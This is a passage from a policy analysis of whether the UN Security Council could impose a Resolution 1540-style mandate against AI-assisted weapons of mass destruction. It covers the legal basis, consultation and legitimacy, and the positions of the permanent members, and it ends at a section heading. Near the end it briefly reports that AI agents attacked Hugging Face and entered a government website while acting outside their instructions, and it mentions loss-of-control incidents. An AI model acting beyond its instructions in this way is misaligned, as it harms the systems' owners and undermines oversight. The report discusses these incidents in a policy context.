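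Finally, legislation must be necessary and proportionate, so Talmon considers it always emergency legislation. Existing treaties and customary law must be inadequate for the purpose, but they need not be completely absent. When the Council adopted Resolution 1373, a convention against terrorist financing already existed, but only four states had joined it and it was far from entering into force. The duties that such legislation creates can be permanent. Because the Council has wide discretion to judge proportionality, only a manifestly disproportionate law would breach the Charter.

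### A narrow finding on AI and a broad one

If the Council found that non-state actors threaten the peace when they seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including with the help of AI, only the mention of AI as a means would be new, because the Council has already declared the spread of these weapons a threat. Council members had already addressed technology as a means in 1992, when their president declared on their behalf that they would work to prevent the spread of technology that helps in researching or producing WMD. The declaration did not bind states, but the Council reaffirmed it in the preamble to Resolution 1540.

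The precedent also suggests that the Council need not wait for an attack. In Resolution 1540 it expressed grave concern at the "risk" that non-state actors "may acquire" nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it imposed controls on equipment several steps removed from their use. By the same reasoning, the Council could take preventive measures on AI capabilities that are equally remote from an attack.

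The Council would still need to show a plausible connection between the capability and the weapons. Because the evidence of uplift is mostly about biology, a critic could fairly call a finding that covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons premature. Calling the finding unlawful would be harder, because Article 39 gives the Council so much discretion.

The duties would have to match the finding. Controls on models with a covered capability would have the genuine link that Talmon requires, but a duty to license every chatbot would not. It is less certain that a mandate would be necessary. No treaty deals specifically with AI that helps people make WMD, which favours a mandate. But if a new resolution took years to negotiate, as Nicolini fears, the Council could hardly argue that a treaty would have been too slow.

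The Council might conceivably instead declare advanced AI in itself a threat to the peace. Sergeev and Lee argue in *From State Security to Human Security* that the Council's practice is moving from protecting states towards protecting people, including from public health emergencies. In Resolution 2177 of 2014, the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. The resolution is a useful precedent for a broad finding but a poor one for broad legislation, because Ebola was already killing people in identifiable countries and the Council did not invoke Chapter VII to impose permanent duties on all states.

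AI as such has no single connection with the use of force, and declaring it a threat would cover thousands of products that endanger nobody. Controls that broad would come close to regulating an industry in general, as in Talmon's example of finance. They would also be harder to justify as proportionate, and if they covered states' weapons, they would raise the problem under Article 26.

Loss of control is a harder case. The incidents that Bengio described to the Council suggest that the danger is not hypothetical, and a finding about it could be much narrower than one about AI as a whole. But the finding would need its own evidence of a link to armed conflict or mass harm, because the Council's earlier findings on terrorists and WMD would not establish that link. On the Council's present practice, a finding limited to WMD would be much easier to defend.

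### Who could review an excess of power

No court automatically reviews the Council's decisions, and Talmon notes that there is no procedure for testing whether its legislation is lawful. The Tadić judges insisted that the Council is not above the law, but they could consider its powers only because a defendant had challenged the tribunal that was trying him. They upheld the tribunal's creation. Two years later, trial judges at the tribunal for Rwanda were more deferential, holding that courts could not review the Council's discretionary assessments, such as whether a threat to the peace exists.

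The International Court of Justice could consider the question in a dispute between two states, if it had jurisdiction over both. The General Assembly could also ask it for an advisory opinion, which would carry authority but would not bind the Council. The court may have come closest in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, which described the situation there as "validly declared illegal". Talmon takes this as a sign that the judges had at least implicitly examined whether the Council's action was valid.

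A company that objected to an AI mandate would probably challenge its government's implementing law in a national court. The court might strike down that law under the national constitution without ruling on the Council's powers, and the state's international duty would remain. Regional courts can have a similar effect. Gordon's *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy* cites European rulings that found some of the Council's enforcement actions inconsistent with international law.

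The other checks are political. In the discussion paper *The Security Council as World Legislator*, Chesterman (2004) notes that the General Assembly can censure the Council or use its control of the UN budget. Budget control could matter for a mandate that depended on expert staff. States can also refuse to comply. This is risky for one government acting alone, since the Council could respond with sanctions, but much less so for a large group. An AI mandate would depend on legislation in nearly 200 countries, and the Council has no practical way to punish most of them at once.

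## Consultation and consent: the cost in legitimacy and ways to lower it

Without a practical threat of punishment, an AI mandate would work only if most governments carried it out more or less willingly. Their willingness would depend partly on legitimacy, meaning whether they accept that the Council had the right to make the rule. Even a lawful mandate can lack legitimacy.

Fifteen states would write law for all 193 UN members, 178 of which would have no vote. The five permanent members could veto any duty that hurt them. In 2004 Pakistan's ambassador argued that a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes was not the right one to oversee non-proliferation, according to the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), the verbatim record of a debate six days before the vote on Resolution 1540. The same complaint would apply to AI, since the United States and China are home to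 most of the leading developers and either could veto a duty that burdened its own companies.

A Chapter VII resolution binds a state before its national parliament has debated it, so legislators can only decide how to comply.

A government that resents not being consulted can comply only on paper. The requirement for "appropriate effective" laws is loose enough that a state can pass a weak statute, submit a report and not enforce the law. Grudging compliance is hard to document because it looks much like a shortage of money or staff. At a Council debate in February 2007, almost three years after the vote, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's legislative role and Cuba objected to "deliberately ambiguous provisions", Reaching Critical Will reports. Wang finds that the Council has since largely avoided such resolutions, which suggests that the loss of legitimacy also hinders later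 attempts. None of this shows that any state failed to pass a law because it had not been consulted.

### The negotiation of Resolution 1540

The United States began circulating a draft in December 2003. It urged states to tighten their laws and export controls and asked them to help implement the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for intercepting suspect shipments, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Circulates Draft UN Resolution to Prevent Proliferation*. The five permanent members negotiated among themselves for about four months. Early versions called on states "to cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" that would contribute to the weapons, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. China questioned the legality of intercepting ships, and the United States removed the reference to interdiction,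 the Arms Control Association reports. Russia had also refused to accept the draft while it contained the term, according to the news agency IPS.

The United States and Britain submitted the draft of Resolution 1540 to the full Council on 24 March 2004. A week later, a diplomat from one of the elected members told Deen (2004) that the five permanent members had drafted the entire text behind closed doors "with hardly any inputs from us". The Acronym Institute gives a more favourable account, in which the talks were formally closed but participants deliberately let other governments, journalists and campaigners follow the drafts and comment on them. Both accounts can be true, because seeing a leaked draft does not give a government the power to change it.

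The sponsors then explained the text to regional groups and to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, and produced a revised draft on 15 April. Six countries outside the Council (Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland) asked for an open debate, which took place on 22 April. It drew about 50 speakers, according to UN News' *Threats from non-state users of WMDs discussed in UN Security Council* (2004). The Council's president asked each speaker to keep to four minutes. By then the permanent members had been working on the text for more than four months, and the elected members had formally received it four weeks earlier.

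### What states objected to

UN Press' *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent* is a fair summary of the day. Hardly anyone disputed that terrorists should be kept from these weapons, but speakers disagreed about who should make the rules and what else the rules might permit.

India's position is the most instructive because India had sponsored General Assembly resolutions on the same danger. It accepted that the matter was urgent but objected to the Council's growing habit of legislating for all states, and asked who would "monitor the monitors". According to the UN Security Council record, it also said it would not accept outside norms on matters within its Parliament's jurisdiction. Iran denied that the Charter made the Council a global legislature, and Indonesia held that states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Nepal's delegate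 said later the same day that the draft would impose "tremendous new obligations" on countries that might not have the resources to meet them, according to the UN Security Council.

Pakistan and Cuba feared that a powerful state would treat the resolution's reference to Chapter VII as permission to use force. The sponsors replied that the resolution authorised no enforcement, but Pakistan complained that the sponsors were reluctant to put most of their assurances into the text. A large group of states, including South Africa and Peru, thought it unfair to tighten controls on everyone while saying so little about disarmament by the countries that had nuclear weapons.

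Developing countries also worried about losing access to technology. India said that export controls also brought "indiscriminate technology denial" and had often kept sensitive goods from responsible countries without stopping real proliferators. China wanted a guarantee that all countries, including developing ones, could use and share dual-use advances for peaceful purposes. Iran asked for that right to be stated in an operative paragraph, where it would carry more weight than in the preamble.

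The draft's vagueness troubled both its supporters and its critics. South Africa pointed out that the controls might apply to hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, and that without a list of controlled items nobody would know exactly what to control. Peru and Switzerland also wanted more precision.

Supporters mostly argued that the matter was urgent. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said negotiations could take years. New Zealand called the resolution a "critical stopgap measure" and wanted treaty talks to begin at once. Switzerland thought Council legislation was acceptable only in exceptional circumstances.

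### What consultation changed

The main duty hardly changed between the drafts and the adopted resolution. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted the March draft as requiring states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws", and the final text contains those words.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against non-state actors | "Appropriate effective laws" (Dawn) | The same phrase |
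| Suspect shipments | A call to interdict them "if necessary" (Acronym Institute) | A call for cooperative action against trafficking |
| Life of the committee | Up to six months in the April draft (UN Security Council) | Up to two years |
| Protection of existing treaties | Paragraph 11 in the April draft | Paragraph 5 |
| Disarmament | A reference in the preamble, new in the revised draft | A reference in the preamble |
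| Chapter VII | Applies to the whole text | Applies to the whole text |

Washington made the largest concession, on interdiction, to China, which could have vetoed the draft. It did so in private, before most governments had any formal say. Brazil, which had no veto, circulated an alternative approach on 8 April and a set of amendments on 20 April, but said in the open debate that the sponsors had taken up only a few of its proposals. Brazil, Algeria and Benin all tried and failed to limit Chapter VII to the first three paragraphs.

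Wider consultation had some effect. Many countries thought six months was too short for the committee, and the final text gave it up to two years. This change strengthened the mandate, so concessions do not always weaken a resolution. The sponsors also clarified that the resolution would not force states to join treaties they had rejected, which mattered to India but displeased others. The European Union wanted the Council to ask every state to promote the weapons treaties, and Iran criticised the draft for not requiring states outside the treaties to join them.

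The objectors got spoken assurances about enforcement. Chile had asked for an explicit statement in the resolution, but the adopted text has none. Lawyers can still cite these assurances from the public record when they interpret the resolution, though a clause would have been harder to argue around.

All fifteen Council members, including Pakistan, voted for Resolution 1540. At the adoption meeting, Pakistan's ambassador complained of "a long process of restricted consultations among the five permanent members" but thanked the sponsors for their serious efforts, according to the UN Security Council. Consultation probably helped persuade a sceptical member to vote yes, though it did not convince everyone outside the chamber that the Council should be doing this at all.

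### Whether being heard makes states comply

Johnstone (2008) makes the best-known case for wider consultation in *Legislation and adjudication in the UN security council*. He draws on deliberative democracy, the theory that a decision is legitimate when it results from a real exchange of reasons with the people it affects. He says the Council has a "deliberative deficit" by this standard. Its counter-terrorism regimes, including those under Resolutions 1373 and 1540, need broad international support to work, so he argues that better deliberation would make similar decisions more effective as well as fairer.

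It is plausible that states comply better with a mandate when they had a say in it, and several governments said much the same in 2004. Liechtenstein told the Council that only a text reflecting the views of the wider membership could secure acceptance and effective implementation. But nobody seems to have measured whether states that had a say went on to comply better. The closest evidence is on legitimacy. Binder and Heupel (2015) analysed what states said about the Council in General Assembly debates from 1991 to 2009 and found that it suffers from a legitimacy deficit. Their data are speeches, though, and a government can denounce the Council in a debate and still apply its rules.

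Resolution 1373 fits poorly with the theory that consultation reduces objections. The Council adopted it without an open debate, and Talmon notes that Costa Rica's delegate said the Council had legislated for the rest of the world for the first time in history. Yet the wider membership raised fewer objections to it than to Resolution 1540, on which the sponsors consulted far more. The shock of the September 2001 attacks explains much of the difference, and by 2004 governments could see that the Council was starting to legislate repeatedly. India also complained in the 2004 debate that Resolution 1373 and an earlier sanctions resolution had produced repetitive reports and burdensome bureaucracy "without commensurate results on the ground". Because there are only two cases, and they differ in subject and timing, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of consultation.

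The 2007 debate suggests that capacity may matter more. South Africa, Indonesia, El Salvador, Pakistan and Peru all said that small states found reporting difficult, and New Zealand asked for help on behalf of the Pacific islands. Some of them may have been politely expressing reluctance. Still, consultation does not give a small government the officials it needs to draft export-control laws. Outsiders also find mistakes in the text, as South Africa did when it thought of hospitals and clinics, and that is a better reason to consult on an AI mandate than any gain in compliance.

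### An earlier debate on an actual draft

The Council has discussed AI in open session several times, but never with a draft mandate to consider. General debates let governments state their worries without showing which duties they would accept. A debate on a text would be more useful, particularly if it took place before the permanent members had agreed on terms among themselves. In 2004, the Council voted on Resolution 1540 only six days after the open debate.

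Holding the consultation earlier might add a month or two, a short delay for a permanent law. The sponsors would also need to hear from hospitals, universities and software developers. An earlier consultation could weaken the text, because once a draft is public, every interested government has time to organise against the paragraph it dislikes. The permanent members may respond by settling the hard questions privately before anything is published.

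The Council could also pair consultation with looser duties. *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter* (2011) proposes basing Council law-making on subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where lower ones cannot do the job. France defended Resolution 1540 similarly, saying that the Council set the goals and left each state to choose its own laws and penalties. An AI mandate could do the same, which would leave parliaments more to decide. But giving governments more freedom would also make it easier for one of them to remain a safe haven for AI misuse.

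### A General Assembly resolution first

No state has a veto in the Assembly, so getting its agreement first would partly answer the complaint about numbers. This has been tried, because the Assembly had adopted India's resolutions on terrorists and WMD by consensus in 2002 and 2003. The day before the Council voted on Resolution 1540, India described the draft as a further step in that process (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, 2004). India nevertheless remained one of the strongest critics of Council legislation. The Assembly's resolutions had established agreement on the danger, but not on who should write the law.

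Later in 2004, India added a paragraph taking note of Resolution 1540 to its General Assembly resolution, according to a statement by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN. Sponsors of an AI mandate could reverse the order by going to the Assembly first. They could ask it to recognise AI-assisted WMD development by non-state actors as a danger and to invite the Council to act on it. The invitation is the important part, because India's resolutions do not appear to have contained one.

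Asking the General Assembly to support the mandate could easily take a year. The Assembly might also attach conditions on disarmament or technology transfer that the permanent members would reject, and a divided vote would make the mandate look less legitimate than before. A government that expects to lose the vote would do better not to seek one.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

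In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stimson Center). The panel has 40 members, and the Assembly planned sessions of the dialogue for 2026 and 2027 (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

The panel could help most by independently assessing the evidence that models provide dangerous uplift. Governments with no AI industry would otherwise have to rely on American or Chinese companies' claims. The assessment could also inform the definition of a covered capability. The panel might conclude that the evidence is too thin, as much of it still is. It would need to keep dangerous details out of its public reports, which would make its conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

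Expert advice cannot replace consent, because panel members do not speak for their governments. The dialogue brings governments together, but when it opened in September 2025, delegates discussed social, economic and scientific questions and left military ones aside. They would have to widen the agenda before they could say much about weapons. Klare reports that at a Council debate the day before the dialogue opened, the American delegate rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". A prominent role for UN bodies might therefore please developing countries but lose the support of the United States, a permanent member. Waiting for the 2027 session would also sacrifice much of the speed that makes a Council mandate attractive.

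### Access and assistance for developing countries

The fear of technology denial has, if anything, a stronger basis in AI. When the Council debated AI in September 2025, developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind, according to the Stimson Center. A mandate could put these countries further behind without mentioning them. Developers might withdraw a service from countries whose laws they considered inadequate, or stop publishing open-weight models, which universities and small firms can use without a paid subscription.

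Resolution 1540 offers only a weak remedy, because its language on peaceful cooperation and assistance is not binding. In 2007 Japan and Pakistan thought that the 1540 Committee had already reached the limit of its capacity for assistance and expertise. An AI mandate could improve on this with an operative paragraph stating that the controls apply only to covered capabilities and do not justify refusing access to other systems. For models with a covered capability, supplying countries could promise access through a hosted service with safeguards, but not access to the weights, which would defeat the purpose of the controls.

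A protective clause takes little time to draft, although states would argue about its wording. Assistance costs money every year and needs donors before the duties begin. Assistance is probably the remedy most likely to improve compliance, because it deals with an obstacle that governments have described. Its effect on legitimacy is less certain, because funding would not resolve India's complaint in 2004 about who makes the law.

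### Sunset and review clauses

In 2004, several states wanted Council legislation to be temporary. Switzerland asked for a provisional regime that the Council would review in light of experience, and Nigeria wanted the resolution to provide for its own replacement by a negotiated instrument. The Council set a time limit only for the committee, not for the resolution itself.

The case for an end date is stronger for AI, because a definition of dangerous capability could be out of date within a couple of years. Without an end date, any permanent member can veto the repeal of a bad mandate. A sunset clause protects the wider membership from this, but it also lets any permanent member end a good mandate by vetoing its renewal.

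It also gives slow governments a reason to wait. A parliament that needs three years to pass a law has little incentive to start if the duty may lapse in four. A compulsory review would weaken the mandate less, because the main duties would continue and only the technical definitions would expire unless the Council updated them. Nigeria's idea could work alongside this if a later treaty replaced the mandate country by country. States that joined the treaty would follow its rules and the rest would remain bound by the mandate, so the change would not reopen the gap the mandate was meant to close.

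## Whether the permanent members would agree

Any permanent member could block an AI mandate by voting against it. The five would not all have to vote in favour, because an abstention is not a veto. In November 2025 Russia and China abstained on Resolution 2803, on Gaza, and the Council adopted it with thirteen votes. An AI mandate would bind permanent members that abstained just as it would bind those that voted for it. But parliaments elsewhere might be slow to legislate if the United States or China had only abstained.

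### Three years of meetings

The Council has held at least five high-level meetings on AI and related technology since 2023 but does not appear to have adopted a binding text after any of them. Britain chaired the first, in July 2023. At that meeting, China's delegate said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the American delegate warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

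The United States chaired the next meeting, in December 2024. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Kariuki, the British deputy ambassador, thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on AI. But China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

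By September 2025, when South Korea chaired the Council, speakers addressed weapons and terrorists more directly. Guterres said that AI must never make it easier to acquire or use prohibited weapons (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that diplomats, peacebuilders and terrorists now had "superhuman expertise in our smartphones" (Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*).

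The nearest thing to a joint text came on 31 December 2025, when Slovenia, on its last day on the Council, issued a statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The Stimson Center reports that the four countries recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security and promised to "remain seized" of what AI means for it, but took no position on governance. France was the only permanent member to sign, and it will be the only signatory left on the Council after Denmark and Greece leave at the end of 2026.

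In September 2026 the members were also due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism, their first in five years. According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the talks had reportedly become tense over references to specific groups and language on new technology. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members and creates no legal duties like those in Resolution 1540. If members struggle to agree on a few phrases about technology in such a statement, they will find it harder to agree on them in a binding text.

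France's meeting on AI safety followed on 23 September, and Latvia held an open debate on technology and conflict on 24 November. At the debate, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Latvia and Greece had also created an informal expert group on emerging threats, which first met six days before the debate. Interested members can work on the subject there, but the group cannot bind anyone.

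This list does not show a trend towards agreement, because the Council's presidency rotates every month and the country holding it can organise a debate without getting the others to accept any new rule. Britain, the United States, South Korea, France and Latvia presided over the five meetings, while China and Russia attended as speakers.

### The United States

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the American position on 23 September 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, he said the Council and similar bodies should share best practices and build domestic capacity, not establish a global regulatory scheme. He also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). These statements leave very little room for a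 mandate on AI in general.

They may leave slightly more for a narrow one. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Kratsios also said Americans' own representatives would legislate for them, and told the other delegates, "You should do the same for your people". A 1540-style mandate creates no global regulator and leaves each country to write its own law, but it does remove the choice of whether to legislate. The United States was willing to remove that choice from other countries in 2001 and 2004, when it led the drafting of Resolutions 1373 and 1540.

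How much the mandate would change American law depends on which duties it contains. American law already makes it a crime for a private person to develop a biological weapon, so a duty to punish people who do this with AI would change little. A duty on developers to test and secure their models would require a bigger change. President Trump has argued that the country needs no new AI-specific regulation, and his diplomats would have to vote for a resolution that required it.

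Agreement is most likely on biological weapons. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, with an AI system to verify compliance. He did not propose controls on AI itself, but the offer suggests that the US government, despite its dislike of international rules on AI, does not object to all such rules on weapons. The US would probably be more receptive to a draft presented as a measure against biological terrorism than to one presented as AI governance, even if both contained the same ban.

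American policy is also less settled than Kratsios made it sound. Less than two years before his speech, an American secretary of state chaired the Council's meeting on AI and received praise for his country's leadership in AI governance. A later administration could change the policy again.

### China

China supports UN rules on AI more than the United States does. In September 2026 Fu called for a resolute crackdown on the misuse of AI by terrorist groups, extremists and transnational criminal gangs, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He wanted the UN to be the main channel for global governance and hoped for an early framework with broad consensus. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

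Domestic duties would require little change from Beijing, since it already regulates algorithms and training data. Fu told the Council that technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

China would have difficulty accepting export controls. In the same speech, Fu attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking to keep their technological edge through monopoly. In November he asked states to "avoid overstretching the concept of national security" and not to erect technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. If an AI mandate copied the export controls in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540, China could reasonably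 fear that the United States would cite the mandate to defend those restrictions.

A rule against publishing the weights of models with a covered capability would do the most to stop users from removing safeguards. But Fu encouraged open-source development, and Chinese AI products have won users around the world partly because they are cheap, so the rule might hurt Chinese companies more than American ones that sell access to closed systems.

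China needs the Council less than its praise for the UN suggests. It has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Fu called the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. China can try to shape rules there without giving the United States a veto.

### Russia

Russia objects mainly to making rules on AI in the Security Council. Alexander Repkin, its deputy ambassador, told the September 2026 meeting that Western countries dominate the Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He wanted a specialised UN mechanism to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks and an expert group in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. He accepted that AI carries risks and that people must control it, but said that each state decides what form that control takes. He also said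 that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus.

Russia's veto weakens Repkin's complaint about Western dominance. His point that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats for their views to be properly heard is stronger. But consensus also lets one country stop all the others, and Geneva shows how this can keep negotiations from starting. Repkin praised the experts there for agreeing on a report in early September. In November, about 100 countries pushed there for negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and failed, according to a second *Security Council LIVE* page from Global Issues (2026).

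Russia has taken its own text on AI to the General Assembly, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. A committee of the Assembly approved the draft in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft leaves out military uses of AI. The vote shows that Moscow will support a UN text on AI when it leads the drafting and the text is not binding. It also suggests that the wider membership is divided, since only 44 per cent of the states that voted or abstained supported the draft.

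None of this is a declared refusal to act against terrorists who use AI. In 2025 Repkin's colleague Dmitry Polyansky warned that a technology race without safeguards could threaten humanity's existence and called for regulation, according to Torre News' *Russia cautions against AI ‘arms race’* (2025). Russia has few, if any, leading AI companies to protect, so its reasons for a veto would be political, and a political concession might remove them.

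### France and Britain

France has come closest to making the legal case for a mandate. At the September meeting it argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry more accessible, and by that reasoning the subject falls within the Council's responsibilities. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, urged states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism, according to Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Neither France, which spoke about weapons, nor Fu, who spoke about terrorists, seems to have asked for a Chapter VII resolution covering both.

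Britain's foreign secretary called at the meeting for rigorous testing of frontier models, more government visibility into what AI companies are doing, and stronger defences against misuse. He said Britain was working towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His predecessor, Yvette Cooper, had written in July that the world could not wait for an "AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before agreeing on guardrails, as The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules* reports.

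Principles and standards need not be binding, and Britain may well prefer non-binding ones. In the same speech the foreign secretary described Britain's AI Security Institute as working "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading laboratories. Britain would probably vote for a mandate that Washington accepted, but it seems less likely to sponsor one that Washington had promised to veto.

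### Shared interests

None of the five permanent members wants a terrorist group to have a biological weapon, which gives them one strong reason to agree. That shared interest outlasted the collapse in relations over Ukraine. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Council voted unanimously in Resolution 2663 to renew the 1540 Committee's mandate for ten years.

A mandate on non-state actors would also not restrict the permanent members' own weapons programmes or military AI, because its duties would fall on companies and individuals. A similar focus on non-state actors made Resolution 1540 easier for nuclear-armed states to accept, and it would do the same for a ban on AI misuse. It would help less with controls on AI developers, because governments now treat their leading AI companies as national assets.

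The United States and China have at least started to talk about AI risks. At their summit in September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Trump and Xi Jinping were due to take the matter further in mid-November, and the two countries' shared concerns include people using AI to help build bioweapons. But in the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

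An incident channel is much more limited than a common law on AI, but Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. If they built such systems, each would already be carrying out a duty that a mandate might contain, and would presumably find it much easier to vote to impose that duty on other states.

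Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, is more pessimistic. According to VOA, he thinks the modest results of the September summit may be near the limit of what US-China relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Each side will therefore ask whether a rule slows its own companies more than its rival's. A rule on who may publish or export a model would certainly affect that competition, while a ban on helping terrorists would hardly affect it.

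Precedent is another reason for caution, though perhaps a weaker one than it first appears, because a permanent member that accepted a narrow mandate could still veto any attempt to widen it. However, it could not repeal the mandate without the other four, and it would have conceded that the Council may make general law about AI, which is the drift Kratsios warned of.

### Recent vetoes

Agreement on non-proliferation in general has become much harder. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored sanctions on North Korea since 2009. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The sanctions stayed in force, but the Council lost its main independent source of information on whether states were obeying them. The United States and South Korea had accused Russia of buying arms from North Korea, so the panel had become embarrassing for Moscow.

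Four weeks later the vote split the same way on a US-Japanese draft about weapons in space. The draft affirmed the existing treaty ban on placing nuclear weapons and other WMD in orbit, and called on states not to develop any designed for that purpose. Russia vetoed it, arguing that it should cover all weapons in space. Russia's own draft got seven of the nine votes it needed in May.

Russia and China also appear to have vetoed a text on the expert panel for Iran in September 2026. They had rejected the return of UN sanctions on Iran a year earlier, so their opposition to a panel monitoring those sanctions would not be surprising.

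These disputes concerned particular states or the permanent members' own weapons, and none was about keeping weapons from terrorists, so they are weak evidence that Russia would veto a ban on AI-assisted terrorism. But two of them were over experts whose job was to report on governments, and an AI mandate with a similar independent panel would probably meet the same resistance. The draft on space failed even though it added little to existing law, so a modest AI text could also fail if a permanent member thought the text was aimed at it.

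### Which texts could pass

Given the positions the five permanent members held in late 2026, the Council would be less likely to adopt a mandate with more useful duties. The judgements below are rough because no government has put a draft to the Council.

| Text | Main obstacle | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement against the use of AI by non-state actors to make WMD | Language on technology | Fairly good |
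| Resolution that "calls upon" states to apply their existing WMD laws to misuse of AI | American fear of drift; Russia's preference for other forums | Possible |
| Chapter VII resolution that repeats the ban in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 and names AI as a means | The same, and the precedent of binding law on AI | Unlikely |
| Chapter VII duty to test and secure models with a covered capability | American opposition to regulation; Chinese open-weight models | Very unlikely |
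| The same duty with an independent expert panel | The United States and Russia, probably China | Close to nil |

The third text is the most a sponsor could sensibly try for now. Paragraph 2 already covers such misuse, so the text would impose little new on any permanent member but also add little protection. The fourth contains what advocates of a mandate need, since it would apply to the models before anyone misused them.

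### What would change the vote

A serious attack or a narrow escape would change the odds of agreement most. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 17 days after the attacks of September 2001. Not every alarming event would have this effect. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and on the day of the Council's September meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that another of the company's agents had entered a government website. Governments discussed both incidents, but Kratsios still rejected global rules. In both cases AI acted outside its instructions, and neither involved WMD. A terrorist plot in which investigators found that AI had supplied a missing step towards making a pathogen would fit the 2004 precedent far better.

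Without such an event, agreement would require a bargain. The United States would want no global regulator and full freedom to choose its own laws. China would want an operative paragraph protecting peaceful use and open-source development, and a statement that the mandate does not justify other technology restrictions. Russia would probably ask that the text exclude military AI, as Russia's own General Assembly draft did, and that the monitoring committee work by consensus. France and Britain could most likely accept all of this.

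China's condition on technology restrictions would be the hardest part to settle. Washington is unlikely to accept a clause that casts doubt on its chip controls, and Beijing is unlikely to accept a mandate that strengthens them. The drafters could write that the mandate neither requires nor prohibits export controls on chips, which would let both governments keep their present positions. That clause would not settle how to treat open-weight models, where China's commercial interest conflicts with the purpose of the controls. The sponsors might have to leave those models out to get the resolution adopted, in which case the mandate would not cover the systems that a terrorist could most easily modify.

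## Expanding Resolution 1540 or adopting a new resolution

Governments that want the Council to act on AI-assisted weapons have four routes. The 1540 Committee could interpret the existing resolution to cover AI, either by issuing guidance to states or by revising its matrix, the table where its experts record each state's measures. The Council could adopt a follow-up to Resolution 1540 that names AI, or a separate resolution on AI with its own committee. It could also start with a non-binding text and leave binding rules for later.

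Expanding Resolution 1540 through interpretation is in one respect the hardest option, although it needs no new law. The 1540 Committee has the same fifteen members as the Council but works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, including the ten that have no veto in the Council.

| Route | Who must agree | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Committee guidance or a revised matrix | All fifteen members | One to three years |
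| Follow-up resolution naming AI | Nine members, with no veto | A few months to a year |
| Separate AI resolution and committee | Nine members, with no veto | A year or more |
| Non-binding text | All fifteen for a presidential statement; nine, with no veto, for a resolution | Weeks to months |

The times are guesses from the Council's past practice, and they assume that no permanent member is determined to stop the text.

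### The condition of the 1540 Committee

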